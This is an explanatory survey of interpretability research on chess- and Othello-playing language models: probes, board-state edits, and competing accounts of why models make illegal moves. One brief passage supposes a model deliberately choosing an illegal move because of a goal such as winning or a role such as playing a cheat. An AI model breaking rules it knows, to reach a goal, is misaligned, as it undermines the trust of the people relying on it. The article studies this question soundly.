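# Do language models internally represent game rules, and what explains their invalid moves?

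## Rules, board states and invalid moves

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a text continues. Some researchers train such models from scratch on only the written moves of chess or Othello games. These models learn to produce legal moves most of the time, although nobody gives them the rules. General-purpose models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from a broad range of text, can state the rules of chess but still sometimes play illegal moves. Researchers disagree about what either kind of model encodes about a game and why the invalid moves occur.

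There are three main explanations for a language model's invalid moves. In the completion account, the model produces an invalid move because it is a likely continuation of the text, without using any board state or rules. In the representation account, the model encodes the position and applies rules to it, and an invalid move results from an error somewhere in that process. In the choice account, the model has a legal move available but selects an invalid one because of a goal or a role. Two of these explanations could be true of the same model. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of the games and of the methods for examining a network's internals.

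### The two games and how players write them down

Othello uses an 8-by-8 board and discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Two discs of each colour start on the four centre squares, and Black moves first. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* require a player to place a disc on an empty square so that one or more opposing discs lie in an unbroken straight line between it and another of the player's discs. The player must then flip all the trapped discs. A player must move if such a move is available and otherwise forfeits the turn.

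Othello is hard to follow from a transcript, the written list of moves so far, because discs flip. Suppose Black opens at C4 and White replies at C3. The disc on D4 starts white, turns black after the first move and white again after the second, but D4 never appears in the transcript.

Chess has more rules, set out in the international chess federation's Laws of Chess (FIDE, 2022). A bishop moves any distance along a diagonal but cannot pass over another piece, and it captures by landing on an enemy piece. Players may not make a move that leaves their own king under attack, or "in check". A king may castle by moving two squares towards a rook, which then jumps to the king's other side. Castling is allowed only if neither piece has moved, nothing stands between them, and no enemy piece attacks the square the king leaves, crosses or lands on. When a pawn advances two squares from its starting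 square and lands beside an enemy pawn, the enemy pawn may capture it "en passant", as though it had advanced only one square, but only on the next move.

Each square has a letter for its column (a to h) and a number for its row (1 to 8). In Standard Algebraic Notation (SAN), which the file-format specification *PGN-Standard* describes, a move consists of a piece letter and a destination. Nf3 moves a knight to f3, while a pawn move such as e4 has no piece letter. An "x" marks a capture, a "+" marks a check, and O-O means castling on the king's side. SAN leaves out the starting square unless two pieces of the same type could reach the same destination, whereas the notation of the Universal Chess Interface (UCI) always includes it. Meyer-Kahlen's *UCI (=universal chess interface)* gives e2e4 for a pawn move and e1g1 for White castling. This difference helps in diagnosing errors.

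### State, update rule and validity rule

The arrangement of pieces on a chessboard does not fully determine which moves are legal. The openings 1.e4 a6 2.e5 d5 and 1.e4 d5 2.e5 a6 differ only in the order of Black's moves and lead to identical boards. White can capture en passant with 3.exd6 in the first game, because Black's d-pawn has just advanced two squares. The same string is an illegal move in the second game, because that pawn advanced before White's pawn reached e5.

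Castling also depends on earlier moves, but over a longer stretch of the game. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 a6, White may castle. If the game continues 4.Ke2 Nb8 5.Ke1 Nc6, every piece is back on the same square and it is White's turn again, but White can no longer castle because the king has moved. FIDE therefore counts two positions as the same only if the possible moves are also the same.

The state of a game is therefore everything about the current position on which legality depends. Forsyth-Edwards Notation, or FEN, writes this on one line. The position after 3...a6 above is

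r1bqkbnr/1ppp1ppp/p1n5/1B2p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK2R w KQkq - 0 4

The first field lists the pieces row by row from the top, with capitals for White and digits for runs of empty squares. The next three fields give the side to move, the remaining castling rights and the square, if any, that a pawn has just skipped. The last two fields count moves, and *PGN-Standard* notes that the move number has no effect on which moves are possible.

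*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) defines each game in a family of Othello variants as a triple g = (B₀, V, U), made up of a starting board, a validity rule and an update rule. V takes a state and returns the set of legal moves. U takes a move and a state and returns the next state. To find the legal moves after a transcript, one starts from B₀, applies U once for each move, and then applies V to the result.

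The rule for which moves are valid and the rule for how a move changes the board can vary separately. In one variant, NoMidFlip, Chawla and colleagues kept ordinary Othello's starting position and validity rule but let a move flip only the two outermost trapped discs. In another, DelFlank, a move needs only to touch one of the player's own discs, and it removes trapped discs instead of flipping them. A player could therefore know one rule perfectly and get the other wrong.

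An illegal move is output that can be read as a move but is not in V's set for the current state. Invalid moves include both illegal moves and unreadable output, such as a square that does not exist or a sentence of prose.

### Looking inside a model

Language models handle text as a sequence of tokens. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022) made each square a token, so "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3" became six tokens from a vocabulary of 77. At each point in the sequence, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next.

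That procedure does not label moves as legal or illegal. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, point out that when a model is trained on good players' games, the training target does not separate illegal moves from bad ones. Strong players avoid both, so both are scarce in the data. The observed rate of illegal moves also depends on how the experimenter turns the model's probabilities into moves. If the most probable move is legal but 2 per cent of the probability lies on illegal moves, an experimenter who always takes the most probable move will see no errors in that position, while one who samples moves in proportion to their probability will see about one error in every fifty draws.

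The model processes the tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every position in the sequence, revises it, and passes it to the next layer. These numbers are the model's activations. The models in *MetaOthello* have eight layers, with 512 numbers per position.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations while the model stays fixed. Chawla and colleagues used 64 probes, one per square, each classifying its square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move. Such probes have been the standard tool since the early work on Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on Othello transcripts. For chess, Balogh and Jelasity's probe chooses among thirteen options per square: six piece types in two colours, plus empty. The resulting position is called the decoded board. It doesn't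 include the full game state, so a chess probe of this design could be right about all 64 squares even if the model no longer represented whether White may still castle.

A more serious limit is that a probe can find information in the activations even when the model's output doesn't depend on it. For this reason, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in one part of BAGEL, a multimodal model, a probe read its target property with an accuracy of at least 0.999 at every layer, but editing the activations there had no spatially selective effect.

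For each square and label, a linear probe gives a direction w in the space of activations h. Chawla and colleagues intervened on the model by replacing h with h + γw, where γ sets the strength of the edit, for instance to make a disc read as "yours" instead of "mine". They then compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. A shift to those moves is difficult to explain unless the output depends on the encoded board. A change in the output alone is weak evidence, because a strong enough edit will disturb any network. Chawla and colleagues edited all eight layers at once and acknowledge that this may be excessive.

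With UCI notation, a model can be tested without a classifier. Toshniwal and colleagues gave their chess models a transcript followed by a starting square, such as f1, and read the next token as the destination of the piece on that square. If a bishop is on f1 and the model predicts g1, a move no bishop can make, it has probably lost track of the piece type. If it predicts g2, where White has a pawn, it has probably failed to track the pawn.

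### Four meanings of "represents the rules"

People who argue over whether a model represents the rules of a game often mean different things by it.

The weakest claim is that the model encodes the state. A decoded board that matches the true one is evidence only for this claim. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses roughly this criterion for a "world model". It requires that some simple function of the activations yield the state, but not that the model can simulate the effects of actions.

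A stronger claim is that the model applies the update and validity rules, meaning that it computes the new board from the old one and the legal moves from the new board. Good play alone does not establish this. Li and colleagues observe that a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up move sequences in a table, and that it would be unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game. A model that encodes the state well may also still fail to apply the rules. Toshniwal and colleagues trained one model on 200,000 games in which some moves included a letter for the type of piece. When they prompted it with a piece letter in 1,000 test positions, it always named the square of a piece of that type that could legally move. When they prompted it with a starting square, it named a legal destination 97.0 per cent of the time. The gap shows that a model can reliably find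 a piece that can move and still sometimes move a piece illegally, but it does not show that the validity rule is at fault, since a legal destination also depends on where the other pieces stand.

If a model has been trained on more than one game, as every general-purpose model has, we can also ask whether it represents which rules are in force. Chawla and colleagues trained a single network on a mix of ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip games. They found that a probe could read from its later layers, with about 90 per cent accuracy, how likely each game was given the moves so far. Pushing the fifth layer's activations towards NoMidFlip made moves consistent with that game more probable but hardly changed the decoded NoMidFlip board. So the signal for the rule set is at least partly separate from the encoding of the discs.

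Finally, a model may be able to state the rules. It can have this ability without the other three, and vice versa. A chess model whose vocabulary consists of squares and piece letters cannot state any rules, however well it plays. A general-purpose model can write that bishops move diagonally, a sentence that is common in its training data, but this alone doesn't show how it will move a bishop in a game.

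### One illegal move, four explanations

If a model played 4.Bxf7+ in the earlier position, after 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 a6, the move would be illegal. The bishop on b5 can capture on a6 or c6, or move to a4, c4, d3, e2 or f1. It can't reach f7, which is four columns across and two rows up and so not on a diagonal from b5. White's other bishop is still blocked in on c1. If White had played 3.Bc4 instead, 4.Bxf7+ would be legal because d5 and e6 are empty, though it would be a poor move because the king can take the bishop.

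The string alone is consistent with at least four explanations. Bxf7+ is a common sacrifice in games where the bishop has gone to c4, so the model may have produced a familiar continuation without representing the board. It may have tracked the board but placed the bishop on c4. It may have correctly placed the bishop on b5 but misrepresented how bishops move. Or it may have represented both the board and the rule correctly and still produced an illegal move.

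An easy first step is to have the model write its moves in UCI. The output b5f7 suggests a movement error rather than a misplaced bishop. The output c4f7 starts from an empty square, as expected if the model had the bishop on c4, but it is also a familiar string, so it does not show whether the model misplaced the bishop or repeated a common move.

If the model represents the bishop on c4 instead of b5, it should make other errors too. It should favour Bb3 and Bd5, which are legal only from c4, and underrate Ba4 and Bxc6, which are legal only from b5. A probe should find the bishop on c4, and an intervention that moves it back to b5 should make Bxf7+ less probable and Ba4 more probable. If the model is merely continuing a familiar text, the same intervention should have no effect, and the error should depend on the wording of the transcript. The sequence 1.Nf3 Nc6 2.e4 e5 3.Bb5 a6 reaches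 the same state through a less common move order. A lower error rate there would be weak evidence that wording matters, because unusual wording could also change how well a model tracks the board.

If a model had learned a faulty movement rule for a piece, it would make the same kind of error with that piece across games. For example, it would move bishops in the same illegal pattern in unrelated positions, even when the prompt gives the position in FEN so the model doesn't have to reconstruct it from the moves.

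Deliberate violation is the hardest of the four explanations to establish. It requires evidence that the model distinguished legal from illegal moves when it chose its move, and that a goal or role led it to choose an illegal one. An experimenter can keep the transcript fixed and change only the instructions, for example by making winning the sole aim or telling the model to play a cheat, and see whether the illegal moves depend on the instructions while the model still plays legally when told to. Asking the model afterwards whether Bxf7+ was legal is weaker evidence, because it generates the answer in a new computation and could be correct even if it made the move because it had tracked the bishop to the wrong square.

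## The view that models only complete game text

The completion account began as a criticism of language models in general. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, "without any reference to meaning". They wrote that its text is not grounded in "any model of the world". Part of their case comes from Bender and Koller (2020), who argued that a language pairs forms with meanings, and that a model has no access to the meanings because its training data contain only the forms. Applied to chess, the criticism implies that a model writes Nf3 because that string often follows the strings before it, and that the model represents neither the knight nor the board.

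The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus applies this argument to chess in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025). He defines a world model as a "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representation of some set of things, like the board that a conventional chess program updates after every move, and he argues that language models never form one. In his account, they play openings decently because openings are conventional. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3, for example, the reply Nc6 is one of the most probable continuations, so a model can produce it from statistics alone. White has only twenty possible first moves, but by the middle of the game there are billions of possible positions, and a model has memorized few of them. Marcus says models get lost at this stage and start making illegal moves.

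### Reciting a rule and breaking it

Marcus asked ChatGPT whether a queen can jump over a knight. It correctly answered that only knights can jump. A reader then sent Marcus a game in which ChatGPT's queen jumped over a knight. In a conversation with former world champion Garry Kasparov, reported by The Decoder, Marcus explained the contrast by saying that models repeat the rules because the rules are in their training texts.

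This example doesn't settle much, because ChatGPT might have applied the rule to a board on which it had misplaced the knight. Another of Marcus's examples is even harder to interpret. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, playing White, tried exd7+, a pawn capture that would take a knight and give check. The move was illegal only because the black queen pinned the pawn, so capturing would have exposed White's king. A model that didn't represent the board could have produced this move only by luck or because the transcript happened to make that string likely.

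*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) studied the gap between stating and applying a concept more systematically, though not in board games. It first asks why a few exam questions can show that a person understands something. The paper represents an understanding of a concept as a function f that marks every possible example as valid or invalid, with f* as the correct function. A "keystone" is a small set of questions S such that, for any f a human might hold, agreement with f* on S implies f = f*. Defining a haiku often serves as a keystone, because people who can define one can generally recognise one. The inference fails if models misunderstand things in ways that people never do. A model can then answer every keystone question correctly while f ≠ f*, which the paper calls potemkin understanding.

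Seven models defined 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. When models had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40 per cent of the time at producing an example of it under given constraints, and just as often at editing one. They misclassified about 27 per cent of examples, a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to complete a poem in it, and then recognised that its own words did not rhyme.

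A model that misunderstands a concept may have a consistent but mistaken version of it, or no consistent version at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had each model generate an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judge what it had written. Scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, where 0 means the model's judgments fully agreed with what it had set out to generate and 1 means they agreed no more often than guesses would. In chess, a consistent mistake about a rule would produce the same pattern of illegal moves in game after game, while an incoherent grasp of the rule would not.

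These results make it credible that ChatGPT's correct sentence about queens is weak evidence of how it will move one. They don't support the claim that it has no internal representation of the board. Recognising a slant rhyme doesn't require tracking a position through forty moves, so the experiment can't distinguish failing to apply a rule from applying it correctly to the wrong board. There was also only an informal check that people who understand the concepts would avoid the same errors, so some of the failures may have occurred because the questions were hard.

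### What the training objective rewards

The theoretical argument for the completion account starts from how developers train the models. For a game with moves y₁, …, y_T, training adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used a cross-entropy loss to train the original Othello-GPT. For each turn, the loss depends only on the probability that the model gave to the move actually played, and it has no term for legality.

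Suppose a training game reaches the position after 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 a6 and continues 4.Ba4. If each move is one token, the training step raises the score of Ba4 and lowers the score of every other move in proportion to the probability the model gave that move. Bxf7+ is illegal here, while Bf1 is a legal retreat that strong players avoid. If the model gave each of them 2 per cent, the step lowers both scores by the same amount. Bf1 might appear occasionally in millions of master games, while Bxf7+ never would. That small difference is the only evidence these games provide about the legality of the two moves in this position.

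Balogh and Jelasity, who made this point about strong players' games, trained some of their chess models on a different target. It spreads probability evenly over all the squares from which the player can move a piece, and then over that piece's legal destinations. This gives the models a direct signal about which moves are legal.

Random games also help separate illegal moves from bad ones, because in random play a terrible legal move is as common as a good one. Li and colleagues trained one Othello model on 20 million random games and another on about 140,000 championship games. The first model's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time and the second's 5.17 per cent. Because the collections differed so much in size, this result doesn't show that good games teach the rules badly. In chess, Balogh and Jelasity compared collections of equal size. Their models trained on 500,000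 games, whether random or high-quality, made legal moves between 94.65 and 96.71 per cent of the time on test games of the same kind. Models trained on the largest collections, with 8 to 16 million games, reached at least 99.75 per cent for both kinds of game. The amount of data therefore probably explains more of the Othello difference than the quality of the play does.

The training objective also suggests which wrong answers a model will give. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) starts from Bayes' rule, by which the output that maximises P(output | input) also maximises P(input | output) × P(output). P(output) is how common the output is in general. If a task has only one right answer, P(input | output) is zero for every other answer, so how common those answers are shouldn't matter. But a trained network's estimates are never exact. If it gives a wrong answer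 a small value instead of zero, and that answer is a very common string, the model can output it instead of the right answer.

This is a good explanation of how a model could play 4.Bxf7+ with its bishop on b5. No legal game contains that sequence, so a perfect estimate would rule the move out, but a slightly imperfect one can allow it because the same sacrifice appears in many other games. McCoy and colleagues claim that models will behave roughly as if they calculated the two factors separately, without supposing that they actually do.

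They tested the idea with tasks such as decoding rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places in the alphabet. The procedure is the same for every message, yet GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 per cent when it was improbable. Some of its errors were fluent but unrelated to the input. With a rarer cipher that shifts letters twelve places, it decoded a message about something not being planned from the beginning as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

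Training a model to reason step by step reduces this effect but does not remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave the cipher test to OpenAI's o1, which got 92 per cent right for the most probable answers and 47 per cent for the least probable. Across all four tasks where they varied the answer's probability, o1 also tended to generate more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable. None of these tasks is a board game, so extending the result to chess moves is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

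### Legal moves without a board

A high rate of legal moves does not by itself refute the completion account. To show why, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) invented a game called cumulative Connect-4 in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns of n rows each. A player may choose any column that isn't full, and play continues until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The state is just the number of discs in each column.

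A model that ignores the transcript and gives each column a probability of 1/7 on every turn has no information about the board. With n = 1,000, each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so there are 1,001⁷ states. In 1,000⁷ of them, or about 99.3 per cent, no column is full and every move is legal. The model can make an illegal move only in the remaining 0.7 per cent, so it would look almost perfect on a test that samples states at random.

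The example works because the only rule almost never applies. With six rows, as on an ordinary Connect-4 board, the share of states without a full column falls to (6/7)⁷, or about 34 per cent. Othello rules out far more moves. Li and colleagues found that Othello-GPT's top prediction was illegal 93.29 per cent of the time before any training, so the trained model's error rate of 0.01 per cent must come from something that varies with the position.

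Memorised games can't explain the model's low error rate either. Li and colleagues trained another model on 20 million games, none of which began with C5. Othello has four possible opening moves, so this excluded a quarter of the game tree, yet the model's error rate was only 0.02 per cent. A defender of the completion account can reply that the model learned patterns more general than whole games. The defender then needs to explain how using patterns that identify the right squares, even in positions absent from the training data, differs from keeping track of the board.

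### From "trained to predict" to "has no board"

Calling a language model a next-token predictor describes its output but not the mechanism that produces it, so the description doesn't settle whether the model represents the board. The argument that a model trained only to predict the next token can't be doing anything else, and so has no internal board, is an example of what Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call the "Re-description Fallacy".

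In fact the training objective gives a model a reason to track the state. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each move really follows each transcript. An illegal move never follows in a collection of legal games, so a perfect predictor gives it no probability. Consider again the openings 1.e4 a6 2.e5 d5 and 1.e4 d5 2.e5 a6, which lead to identical boards. A perfect predictor has to allow 3.exd6 after the first and exclude it after the second, which means that it must preserve the difference between the two states. Vafa and colleagues prove a general version of this. If, after every valid sequence, a model gives positive probability to all the valid next tokens and no others, then the sequences it can generate are exactly the valid ones. (A perfect predictor of strong players' games might fall short of this by leaving out legal moves that nobody plays,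 but it would still never make an illegal one.)

A better argument for the completion account is that real models aren't perfect predictors. Suppose a model predicts perfectly except that it puts 1 per cent of its probability on illegal moves. Its loss rises by −ln(0.99), or about 0.01 per move. For comparison, a position in which players choose equally often between two good moves contributes ln 2, or about 0.69, to the loss of even a perfect predictor. Training therefore only weakly discourages the last illegal moves, especially in positions that seldom occur. This explains why some errors survive, but it doesn't show that the model lacks an internal representation of the board.

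The argument from form and meaning is also weaker for games than for ordinary language. Bender and Koller's followers would say that a reader needs some contact with kettles to understand the sentence "the kettle is hot". In chess and Othello, however, the rules and the moves so far completely determine the state of the game. The rules aren't written in the transcripts, but they produce regularities there that a model could learn.

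Marcus relies instead on the fact that nobody can point to an explicit data structure where a language model stores its facts. Programmers don't design such a structure, but training might still produce a representation that researchers can find by experiment. Marcus allows that Othello may be an exception, and calls the work on it the only solid result he has seen in favour of a world model. So even on his view, researchers have to examine a particular model to find out whether it represents the board.

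This leaves two versions of the completion account. On the strong version, the model's output doesn't depend on any encoding of the state. Bender, Gebru and colleagues' general claim implies this, and Marcus comes close to it for chess. On the weak version, the model uses the state, but a familiar string can override it. McCoy and colleagues' argument supports only the weak version, since they say that improbable answers are harder for models to produce, not impossible. A single well-controlled intervention on the encoded board that shifted the output as expected would refute the strong version for that model. It wouldn't refute the weak version, which allows that the board matters most of the time.

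### What the completion account predicts

If the completion account is right, invalid moves should mostly be common strings, and more specifically strings that are common after similar moves. Counting how often an illegal move appears in game databases isn't enough to test this. Almost any move that strong players make is fairly common, and a model whose internal board had a piece on the wrong square would also tend to choose a normal move for that board. A better test compares illegal moves that are equally plausible on some slightly wrong board but differ in how often they appear in games; the model should play the more common ones more often. If it often played illegal moves that hardly ever appear in any game, that would count against both versions of the account.

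Invalid moves should also increase in unfamiliar positions. The blogger yosefk (2025), in *LLMs aren't world models*, deliberately played weak moves against a new model, expecting it to have seen the good ones many times. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, found this increase in general-purpose models, even though they gave the models each position in FEN. This increase is weak evidence by itself, because a model that uses a board might also read or update an unusual one less accurately.

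This view's most distinctive prediction is that correcting the decoded board won't remove the invalid moves. On the strong version, editing the decoded board should have no systematic effect on legal or illegal moves. On the weak version, edits may well change which legal moves the model favours, but many illegal moves will occur when the decoded board is already right. Balogh and Jelasity found something like this when they had their models play Black against an adversarial program. Each game began with moves from the training data, and the program then chose every White move to make the decoded board as inaccurate as possible. Only 19 per cent of the illegal moves that their standard model trained on 16 million online games made in response would have been legal on the decoded board. Errors in the decoded board therefore can't explain the other 81 per cent. The model may have been completing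 a familiar string, but it may also have failed to apply the validity rule to a correct board, or the probe may have read a different encoding from the one the model uses to choose its moves.

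## The view that models track the board and apply rules

According to the representation account, a language model tracks the board and applies the rules, and its invalid moves are errors in a process that usually works. The best evidence comes from small models trained on games, because researchers can edit the board encoded in such a model and check whether its moves change as the rules require.

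This evidence began to accumulate in the early 2020s, when Toshniwal and colleagues used prompts to show that their chess models behaved as if they were tracking the pieces. They didn't look for a representation of the board in the activations. Li and colleagues, who name that work as a major motivation, looked for one in Othello-GPT in 2022.

### Finding and editing a board in Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Each token starts as a random list of numbers, so before training the network has no information about which squares are neighbours. The version trained on 20 million random games made an illegal top prediction 0.01 per cent of the time.

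Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which score each label by a weighted sum of the activations, got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong at every layer. That was not much better than the 27 to 29 per cent error rate of linear probes on a network with random weights. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time, but probes on a random network beat that because its activations still preserve some trace of the moves in the transcript. The error rate of nonlinear probes, which are small two-layer neural networks, fell to 1.7 per cent at the seventh layer, while on the random network it stayed at about 26 per cent. On the model trained on championship games, the best nonlinear probe was wrong 9.4 per cent of the time.

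The next step was to edit the board represented in the model's activations. For example, after Black plays C4 and White replies C3, Black can play C2, D3, E6 or F5. If D4 held a black disc instead of a white one, D3 would be illegal because it would no longer trap anything. B2 and F6 would become legal because the white discs on C3 and E5 would each lie between one of those squares and D4. Editing the activations to make D4 black should therefore remove D3 from the model's predicted moves and add B2 and F6, although the transcript stays the same.

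Li and colleagues made their edits with the formula

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here x is the activations, p(x) is the board the probe decodes from them, B′ is the board the experimenters want, L measures the mismatch between the two boards, and α is the step size. The formula adjusts the activations until the probe decodes B′. The experimenters applied it at the last move of the transcript, starting at the fourth layer and repeating it at each later one. The repetition mattered because later layers also use activations from earlier moves, which the experimenters had not edited. In one case they traced layer by layer, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour, and the new colour persisted only after further edits.

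The error count for each edit is the number of illegal moves among the model's N most probable moves, plus the number of legal moves missing from that list, where N is the number of legal moves on the new board. In 1,000 positions from legal play, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the new board before the edit and 0.12 after it. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the new board, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

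The impossible boards are harder for the completion account to explain, because no training game could have continued from one. These results refute the strong version of that account for this model.

Li and colleagues also used edits to find which squares a prediction depends on. They changed each square's encoded content in turn and measured how far the probability of the model's top move fell. In the model trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the championship model, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect of a model that predicts strong players' moves.

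### Mine and yours instead of black and white

The need for nonlinear probes left it unclear whether the model computed the board, because a powerful enough probe could take the list of moves from the activations and compute the board itself. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, suspected that the probe was doing some of the computation and that the model held a simpler representation. Some of the model's neurons seemed to switch on at every other move. One in the fifth layer responded to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the same pattern with the colours swapped on even-numbered moves. This would make sense if the model encoded each disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent.

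A linear probe for colour would fail on a code that marks each disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. Suppose the activation along some direction is +1 when F5 holds a disc of the player to move and −1 when it holds an opponent's disc. On Black's turns +1 means a black disc, and on White's turns it means a white one. A linear probe for "black" gives this number a fixed weight, so it will be wrong on one player's turns whichever sign it uses. A nonlinear probe can combine the number with information about whose turn it is. If the experimenter changes the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe is enough.

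In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested this idea on the weights that Li and colleagues released.

| Method of reading the board | Best accuracy at any layer (%) |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, mine/yours/empty | 99.6 |
| Nonlinear probe, black/white/empty | 98.7 |
| Linear probe, black/white/empty | 75.0 |
| Most common content of the square at that turn | 61.8 |
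| Linear probe on a network with random weights | 37.0 |

The random-network probe scored between 34 and 37 per cent across the layers, below the 61.8 per cent achieved by always naming the most common content of each square. The linear mine/yours probe beat both baselines, with an accuracy of 90.9 per cent at the earliest point tested and 99 per cent by the middle of the network.

The new labels also made editing simpler. To change a disc's owner, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction at each layer. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with the older method. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited layers one at a time and found that the linear code affected the next move only at certain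 layers. The effect appeared about halfway through the model.

The network also encodes which discs the latest move flipped. When Nanda and colleagues subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of those discs, the model's errors, measured against a board where that disc had not flipped, fell from 1.69 to 0.49. This signal is closer to the update rule than the board itself is, because it corresponds to the change from one board to the next. But the model can't be replaying the game one move at a time, because that would take about one layer per move, and the network has eight layers while a game can last 60 moves. So if it "applies the update rule", it must compute the current board in fewer sequential steps than there are moves.

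Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the midpoint of the game, the model's legal moves could sometimes be read correctly from an earlier layer than the full board could, and that this became more common as the game went on. This fits less well with the idea that the model first works out the board and then the legal moves. When few empty squares are left and most of them are legal, a model may be able to find the legal moves without knowing every disc's owner. Edits to the model's internal board still worked in late positions, leaving an average of 0.11 errors, so the model seems to have more than one way of finding a legal move.

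### A chess model trained on human games

The successful edits in these Othello experiments were all made to a model trained on random games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, reports that the same techniques gave poor results on the model trained on human games, and suspects that it was trained on too few games. He trained two chess models on 16 million games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the human Othello collection. The models read transcripts one character at a time, so they even had to learn that "N", "f" and "3" together make one move.

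The 8-layer model made legal moves 99.6 per cent of the time and the 16-layer model 99.8 per cent. Against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, they scored 46 and 64 per cent, counting draws as half a win. In a sample of 100 games, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn, so the models weren't replaying memorised games.

Linear probes correctly identified the contents of 99.1 per cent of squares in the smaller model and 99.6 per cent in the larger one, compared with about 75 per cent in networks with random weights. Accuracy is lower for whole boards, because an error on any of the 64 squares makes the board wrong, as a reader's comment on Karvonen's work, *99.2% square accuracy is consistent with 50% position accuracy*, points out. At 99.6 per cent per square, a decoded board has an average of 64 × 0.004, or about 0.26, wrong squares. If no two errors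 fell on the same board, roughly one board in four would contain a mistake.

To test whether the models used the encoded board, Karvonen took 5,000 positions and, in each, found a piece that the model was about to move, such as a pawn on c2. He subtracted the probe's "my pawn on c2" direction from the activations, left the transcript unchanged, and sampled five moves. He then checked whether those moves were legal on a board with the pawn removed. Without the edit, the 16-layer model's moves were legal on the altered board only 40.5 per cent of the time, mostly because it kept moving the missing piece. With the edit, 92.0 per cent were legal. For the 8-layer model, the share rose from 41.0 to 90.4 per cent.

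The edit changed how the model moved other pieces, as well as discouraging moves from c2. After the edit, 92.0 per cent of the 16-layer model's moves were legal on the altered board, but only 85.4 per cent were legal on the real one, down from 99.9 per cent, because the model started moving pieces onto squares that the deleted piece still occupied. At least 6.6 per cent of its moves were therefore legal only if the piece was gone. Discouraging moves from c2 would raise the score on the altered board even if the model didn't represent the board, but it wouldn't produce these moves.

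The edits were cruder than those in Othello. Removing the c2 pawn also blurred the encoding of other pawns, and 8 per cent of the larger model's moves were illegal even on the altered board. Success also depended on which layer was edited. In the 8-layer model, editing the fifth layer alone succeeded 85.5 per cent of the time, compared with 7.7 per cent for the first layer. This agrees with the finding in Othello that the board encoding takes effect around the middle of the network. In a later test on a chess-playing transformer, *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) reports an 88 per cent success rate for edits with linear probes. Edits based on sparse autoencoders, which try to separate activations into features without labels, succeeded only 41 per cent of the time.

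### The strength of the players

Human games also contain information that random games lack. Karvonen trained a probe to tell whether the players' Elo rating, the usual measure of chess strength, was below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5 per cent of the time on the 16-layer model and 69.3 per cent on a network of the same size with random weights. Estimating the players' strength helps to predict their next move, so training favours it.

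He then averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games between strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak ones, and used the difference as a "skill vector". In games from the normal starting position, adding it raised the 16-layer model's win rate against Stockfish slightly, from 69.6 to 72.3 per cent, and subtracting it cut the rate to 11.9 per cent. Adding it helped much more when each game began with 20 random moves, raising the 16-layer model's win rate from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent and the 8-layer model's from 15.7 to 31.3 per cent.

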